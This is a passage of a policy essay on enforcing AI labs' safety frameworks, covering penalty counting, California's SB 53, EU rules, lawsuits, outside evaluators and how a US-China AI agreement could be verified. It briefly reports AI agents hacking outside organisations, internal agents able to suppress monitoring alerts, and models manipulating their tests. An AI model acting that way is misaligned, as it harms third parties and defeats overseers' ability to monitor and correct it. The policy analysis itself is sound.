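| Each incident that OpenAI allegedly left undisclosed | 53 | $132,500 | $265,000 |
| Each incident that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each person who read a misleading safety claim (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

Californian judges have some freedom in how they count violations, and the last method has a precedent. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading claims about pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted individual communications as violations, at $1,250 each, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.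 Even at that rate, 80 violations would come to only $800,000.

The other remedies may therefore matter more. Making a company give up its profits from a breach removes the gain however many violations there were, although it would be hard to show how much OpenAI earned by testing unreleased models carelessly. A court order could require isolated test environments, constant monitoring or outside inspection. OpenAI would need a court to change the order, which it doesn't need to rewrite its own safety policy, and a company that disobeys a court order risks further penalties for contempt. But a judge with little technical knowledge would be supervising research that changes every month.

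A request for a court order may influence a company before a judge rules on it. In September, Florida asked its court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, a spokesperson told Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Florida's request may have contributed to the pause, but so may the hacking incidents and the alarm they caused.

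### Laws that make safety frameworks binding

A more direct approach is to require companies by law to follow what they publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Departing from the framework is itself a violation, so the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue, according to another firm, Latham & Watkins.

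The first public dispute over compliance came within six weeks. Altman had described OpenAI's new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had then released the model without the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous about whether the extra safeguards applied only to models with greater autonomy, while Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, thought it was clear. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged breach embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026), because the law largely lets companies choose their own plan.

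The July attack exposed a different weakness in SB 53. The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack, and the company did so voluntarily, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Before passing the bill, legislators had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to an official analysis by the California State Assembly. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation.

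New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act impose similar duties:

| Law | What it requires of large developers | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
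| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how a regulator can give weight to a voluntary signature. The AI Act states duties in broad terms, and the code, published in July 2025, details how a company can meet them. Signatories can cite the code as evidence that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta has the same duties under the Act but must find another way to show that it meets them. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that ignores it loses that evidence and risks a fine under the Act of up to 3% of annual revenue. A company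 with $100 billion in revenue could be fined up to $3 billion, which is 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

The EU has not yet shown how it will use this power against a frontier developer. Its AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One likely difficulty is that most of the Act's duties concern models that companies have put on the European market, but the July attack came from experimental models.

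Enforcement also depends on staff. Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but private groups can ask for court orders under the Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a plaintiff base a claim on the breach of another statute, so it might allow groups to enforce SB 53 indirectly.

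Four non-profits filed a much broader case under the Unfair Competition Law on 12 November. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The practices they call unlawful go well beyond breaking a published framework and include building AI that improves itself. Much of their evidence is warnings from the companies' own executives. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also face the antitrust suit, in which different plaintiffs accuse them of agreeing to slow development.

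Companies may also challenge disclosure laws. Musk's xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it forces them to speak and to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, expects similar constitutional arguments against other transparency rules. A federal court refused to suspend the training-data law while the case continued, and xAI appealed (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). But a judge in Colorado barred the state from enforcing its AI law until the court rules on xAI's request to suspend it (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

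### Whether companies will promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking any commitment in its safety framework, it has a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments. Suppose a company aims to run 40 tests on each model but falls short one time in ten, and the fine for breaking its promise is $1 million. If it promises 40 tests, it will pay an average of $100,000 per model in fines. If it promises 30 and falls short of that only one time in a hundred, the average drops to $10,000. Its lawyers would recommend promising 30. The company might still run 40, in which case the law would have weakened its promise without changing its conduct. But it could then cut ten tests when a deadline was close without being fined.

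There is some evidence that companies may weaken their promises when law makes them enforceable, though other explanations also fit. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons. Google DeepMind and xAI had loosened their wording in 2025, before the law applied to them. Comparing how safety frameworks change at companies just above and just below the law's $500 million revenue threshold would be a better test, since only those above it have to publish and follow one.

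A company may also disclose less after its own reports are quoted in a lawsuit, unless the law requires the disclosure. Boone notes that Bonta, for example, cites OpenAI's own report that some of its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts.

Legislators can reduce the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum themselves. SB 53 lets a company decide most of what its framework contains. The company must publish a justification within 30 days of any important change, but the law doesn't forbid weaker terms. The European code goes further by specifying what a signatory's framework must contain. However, the tests officials require may soon be out of date, and a minimum doesn't stop a company from abandoning promises that go beyond it.

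### Proposals for outside enforcement

AI executives have proposed bodies and laws that would take some of these decisions away from individual companies. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release.

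FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, but federal law requires most firms that trade shares for the public to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules, and FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. An AI body without similar legal backing could publish a bad test result but couldn't stop a release. It would have less power than the nuclear operators' institute, which could turn to a regulator able to close a plant.

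Dario Amodei of Anthropic first proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators permanent access, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed itself to this in September, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make such evaluators compulsory. In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei outlined broader legislation:

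- companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside tests and host evaluators;
- the government could block a training run that it considered too risky;
- a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. The waiting period is easier to check than most safety promises, because evaluators inside a company could see when the company began using a model for research. They would still have to decide which models were "much stronger".

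Jakub Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits. These would restrain developers more but be harder to enforce, because a company may learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then the company may already have crossed the limit. The companies might also need an antitrust exemption to make such an agreement.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone must also set standards for measurement, tell people outside the company about failed tests and make the company fix the problems they reveal. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution raised a similar objection, calling auditors under the present commitments "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".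 A statute could address that, but not her other concern, that regulation will be weaker without scientifically valid ways to test models.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears that a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules for everyone. He particularly objects to Amodei's idea of exempting frontier companies from antitrust restrictions so they can coordinate. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before addressing safety.

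David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees. Compulsory evaluators could raise smaller rivals' costs, and the largest companies would strongly influence any standards they helped to write. The charge fits the evaluators and standards better than the power to block training, which the government could use against Anthropic itself. Congress could reduce the risk by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as SB 53 does, and by keeping company executives out of the body that decides whether a model has passed.

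Sacks had said security laws would punish careless companies, and California's case may show how far existing laws can do so. The Democrats' midterm victory makes a new federal law more likely, although Trump could still veto one.

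## Whether an AI agreement between states could be verified and enforced

American law can make OpenAI follow its own safety framework, but it can do little to constrain a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek. Limiting both companies would require an agreement between their governments. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither had accepted any limit on what it may build.

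### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Each government then published a list of results, and both lists contain the same two items on AI.

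China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The countries would hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and would establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list, however, calls the technology AI.

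An outsider could check whether the November meeting took place and whether the channel exists, but not much else. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing could stay silent without violating any stated duty. The channel could still be useful for the same reason the Cold War hotline was.

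Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told reporters they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's official account had one line on the subject.

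The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The line that Thorbecke quotes from China's account says that AI should stay "always under human control" but does not mention military decisions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

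Even a detailed written agreement to require human involvement in military strikes would be hard to check. Other countries can see a missile strike but not how someone decided on it, and a commander who approves every target a program suggests within two seconds still counts as involved. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that promise, but outsiders have no way to check it either.

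Britain wants a broader agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, which he hopes to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
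- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Negotiators could turn the aims on reporting and independent checks into checkable duties by adding deadlines and naming the experts. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a tight timetable, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He could go ahead with a smaller group of willing countries, but a group without the United States and China would leave out most developers of frontier AI.

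### What an agreement could limit

Most detailed proposals start with computing power, because chips and electricity are easier to measure than what a model can do. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

A rough calculation shows how visible such a run would be. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that. Finishing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 33,000 American homes use. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take only 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, which would be easy to hide in an ordinary office building. Newer chips need less power for the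 same work.

A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly. Governments could agree, for example, that nobody may build a model able to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without human help. Checking this requires access to the model, and a developer that wanted to pass could withhold the prompts and tools that bring out the model's full abilities. Testers also can only look for dangers they have thought of.

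Limits on deployment vary most in how easy they are to check. If a country promised not to let its companies publish the weights of dangerous models, anyone could see a breach. A promise not to use AI to design its successors would be much harder to check, because a company could do this entirely on its own computers.

An agreement could also require countries to tell each other what they are building without limiting what they build. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a deal in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance. Undeclared runs of that size would be illegal, but declared ones could go ahead under monitoring. Daley calls advance notice a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities. It would reduce the risk of nasty surprises without requiring either country to stop.

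### How others could check

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Available today? | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | How much computing power a country has | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what any chip is doing | Partly, from sales records, but no shared register exists | Total capacity and where it is |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large sites are and how much power they draw | Small or disguised sites, and the purpose of the work | Yes | Little that its spies don't know |
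| Data-centre visits | Whether declared chips are present and how they are connected | Secret sites, and changes between visits | The skills exist, but no treaty allows it | Layout, suppliers and security weaknesses |
| Records of training runs | The size of a run and whether it matches the declaration | Runs left out of the records | Companies keep logs, but nobody has a proven way to check a rival's | Possibly training methods and data |
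| Chips that report their own use | Whether a chip took part in a declared run | Older chips and chips someone has altered | Some security features exist, but not a complete system | Little, if the design works |
| On-site evaluators | Abilities, safeguards and internal use | Work at other sites, and abilities nobody tests for | Beginning at American companies | A great deal |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and the intentions behind them | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff | Yes, but protection varies by country | Whatever the person reveals |

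Most of the other methods depend on a chip inventory, because inspectors can't examine chips they don't know about. The main weakness of an inventory is smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would be enough for nearly five simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

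Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of the whole inventory. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 for a banned run. If inspectors pick 100 chips at random, they have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one of the 5,000. If the company uses only 1,000, the chance falls to 63%, and a second sample of the same size would raise it to 87%.

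The records could be false, so inspectors would also repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training run. If they start from one saved snapshot of the model and use the recorded data, they should get a result very close to the next snapshot. This takes a small fraction of the original computing power, but it requires the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. One solution is to run the check on a sealed computer that both countries have inspected and that reports only whether the records match. Each country would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

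Chips could automate some of the verification by signing a record of their activity with a cryptographic key that the owner can't copy. Daley describes this as a step beyond ordinary usage logs, because the chip could confirm how someone had used it without disclosing the training process. But the signature would have to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. Chips already in use would need to be replaced or fitted with separate monitoring devices.

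*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the most thorough of the technical papers, identifies six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Three independent methods that each have a 50% chance of catching a breach would together catch it 87.5% of the time. But methods that monitor declared chips would all miss a breach on secret ones. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify such rules, but many of the tools don't exist yet or have not been rigorously tested.

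Methods that rely on people work best against secret sites, because a large training run needs engineers, builders and electricians. They also work unevenly, because legal protection for whistleblowers varies. California protects AI whistleblowers from retaliation, whereas a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners could face prosecution for revealing state secrets. An American who reported a classified project would run a similar risk.

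In Daley's proposal, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A technical secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something did not match. Daley warns that better tools may not make an agreement more likely. AI that helps inspectors spot a breach in the records would also help them deduce secrets from the same data. If the inspected country then reveals less, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the deal will demand more proof.

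How much doubt a government accepts is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The two countries also disagreed about procedures, and later that year they signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

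### Is AI harder to control than missiles?

A trained AI model is a file, and even one with a trillion parameters would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. A government could hide a copy before inspectors arrived, so countries could not disarm by destroying models the way the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty. This objection is much stronger against bans on possessing a model than against limits on training one, because training requires thousands of chips running for months. Running millions of copies also takes large data centres.

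AI data centres serve both civilian and military purposes. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions by day and train a model at night, so counting them doesn't reveal whether a country is complying, a problem missile inspectors rarely had. Training used to be easier to recognise because thousands of chips had to exchange data constantly. Developers now also improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results, and much of that work looks like ordinary use.

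Improvements in training methods would also weaken a fixed limit on computing power. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that kept to the same limit for two years could do what had previously taken eight times as much computing power. Negotiators could lower the limit, but one set one-eighth as high would cover many more sites, including smaller ones. Fauchet expects any standard to need revision within a year or two, which is faster than most countries ratify treaties. A technical body would need the power to change the limit, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty.

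The most serious objection is that a small lead might become permanent. The nuclear powers could accept rough equality because each could still destroy the other. Daley sees no similar reason for restraint if the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI would dominate the rest. The leading country would not even agree to declare its training runs, because the warning would help its rival catch up.

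Supporters of an agreement reply that AI also has physical bottlenecks. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Few industries would be so easy to track from the factory. However, this advantage is shrinking. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Once China makes enough of its own chips, foreign sales records will no longer show how much computing power it has.

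They also argue that both governments fear losing control of AI. Thorbecke notes that a policy document Beijing released in September now lists loss of control among the risks, and that the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate machines that threaten its power. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu has called for international cooperation on AI that improves itself. Chinese companies have also become more open. Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model, including independent tests of the most serious risks.

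This fear matters because it can change what each side gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual restraint was worth 3 points to each side, and breaking the agreement while the other side kept to it was worth 5. Suppose a breach might instead lead to a disaster, worth −10 to the country that broke the agreement. If the chance of disaster is p, a breach is worth 5(1 − p) − 10p on average, or 5 − 15p. This is less than 3 when p is above about 13%. A government that believed the risk was that high would keep to the agreement as long as it expected the other side to do so, and would need inspections mainly for reassurance that the other side was complying. A government that put the risk at 5% would still be tempted to cheat, because a breach would be worth 4.25 points.

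There is little sign that Washington thinks the risk from its own models is high enough to justify an agreement. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. He evidently considers falling behind more dangerous than moving too fast.

### Wagman's pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that an agreement does not require trust. She is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She thinks the two countries are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, but that neither would benefit from AI that escapes human control or helps someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe. In her view, an agreement should therefore start with those dangers.

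Wagman would not negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, and if these showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, certain kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached it. Her possible warning signs include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
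- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power;
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement becomes the rational choice. She thinks evaluators inside companies could provide some of the technical knowledge, but points out that they don't tell the US government what China is doing, or the Chinese government what the US is doing.

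The plan's main attraction is that governments would not have to slow down immediately. They might find it easier to accept a brake they hope never to use, and they could negotiate it before they know which country would have to stop first. They would be less uncertain about this if one country were already clearly ahead, because that country would expect to see the warning signs in its own laboratories first.

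Some warning signs would also be much easier for outsiders to check than others. A foreign government might notice a surge in computing power from new buildings and electricity demand. Without access to a laboratory, though, it would have to rely on the laboratory's own reports of how much research was being done by AI. A developer that has to stop when it finds a model manipulating its tests also has a reason not to look very hard. The agreement could therefore make the tests compulsory and treat a failure to run them as a breach, which inspectors could establish more easily than a model's intentions.

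Someone must also decide when the signs add up to danger. American and Chinese experts could disagree in good faith about what counts as "faster than safeguards can keep up". If either government can veto the decision, the brake may never work when it is needed, but without a veto both may refuse to sign.

### Who would punish a breach

The UN Security Council could not punish the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, because both can veto its decisions. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be, but does not specify the penalty.

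Advanced chips are the obvious source of economic leverage, but the United States already restricts China's access to them. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne. Washington can't threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell, but it could offer better ones as a reward for compliance and withdraw them after a breach. Critics would object that it was arming a rival. China also has leverage. During its trade dispute with the United States in 2025, it restricted exports of rare-earth minerals, which are needed for many high-technology products.

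The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, has written one of the few complete draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than frontier models already use, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that brings superhuman AI closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a registered site. People could keep using existing models.

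At the efficiency assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single unregistered cluster of that size is not much of a threat. But 100 such clusters working together could do it in 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data over the internet. In practice they would lose a good deal of time, but developers are getting better at training across distant sites.

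MIRI's draft is unusually explicit about punishment. Members would start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail, or there is no time for them, members may take "protective actions", even against a country that never joined. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force.

Such a threat might deter a small country or a company hiding in one. It is much less believable between the United States and China. Each would have to convince the other that it would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country over a training run, possibly on uncertain evidence. Such judgements can go badly wrong, as they did when American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof of guilt. MIRI argues that superhuman AI could kill everyone, so even a war might be the smaller risk. The threat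 is therefore only as credible as that belief, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

The draft would also conflict with existing law. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, so members of MIRI's coalition could not give themselves a legal right to attack an outsider.

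Countries outside an agreement may be easier to influence through markets. The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman formerly chaired, sets international standards against money laundering. It has no treaty and can't fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier. An AI body could similarly list countries that refused inspections, and chip makers and cloud providers could become reluctant to supply them. That could put real pressure on a country that buys its computing power from abroad, but it would put much less on the United States or China.

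The most believable penalty between the two leading powers is for one to stop doing whatever the other has stopped doing. If China hid a training run under Daley's declaration agreement, the United States could stop declaring its own. The United States would lose little by doing this, so China would have good reason to expect it. But the penalty would deter only a government that valued the other's declarations.
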